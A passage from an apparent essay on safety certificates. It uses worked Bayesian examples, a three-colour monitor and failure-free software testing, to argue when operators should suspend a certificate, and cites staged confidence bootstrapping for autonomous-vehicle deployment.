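The first response needs an exception, because one result may be evidence of harm even when every result would break the certificate. Suppose a monitor has three colours. Harmless runs show red 10% of the time, and green and blue 45% each. Harmful runs show red 20% of the time, and each of the other colours between 10% and 70%. If the prior probability of harm is 1%, it rises to 1.98% after red, and is between 0.22% and 1.55% after green or blue. All three colours break a certificate that limits the probability of harm to 1.25%, but red nearly doubles that probability under every distribution in the set.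 Engineers should suspend the certificate after red, even though they could have foreseen that every colour would break it.

The first response also fails if the operator would act differently on different results. After 100,000 tests without failure, the probability that the possibly correlated software's failure rate is too high is at most 3.5%. That bound would still apply if the operator planned to run another 100,000 tests and then deploy the software whatever happened. But a sensible operator would deploy it only if all the tests passed, and for software deployed on that plan the bound is 9.0%. If the certificate requires 95% confidence, the operator should suspend the certificate after 200,000 tests without failure, and check the test cases and how the results were judged.

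Suspension can be partial. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' confidence bootstrapping method, which ties each stage of a vehicle's deployment to a conservative bound on its chance of operating without failure over a limited future period. Exposure starts small and grows as safe operation improves the bound. An operator could likewise reduce the number of runs when the bound gets worse. But where a longer perfect record lowers confidence, more safe operation would not justify restoring those runs, and the operator would need another kind of evidence.
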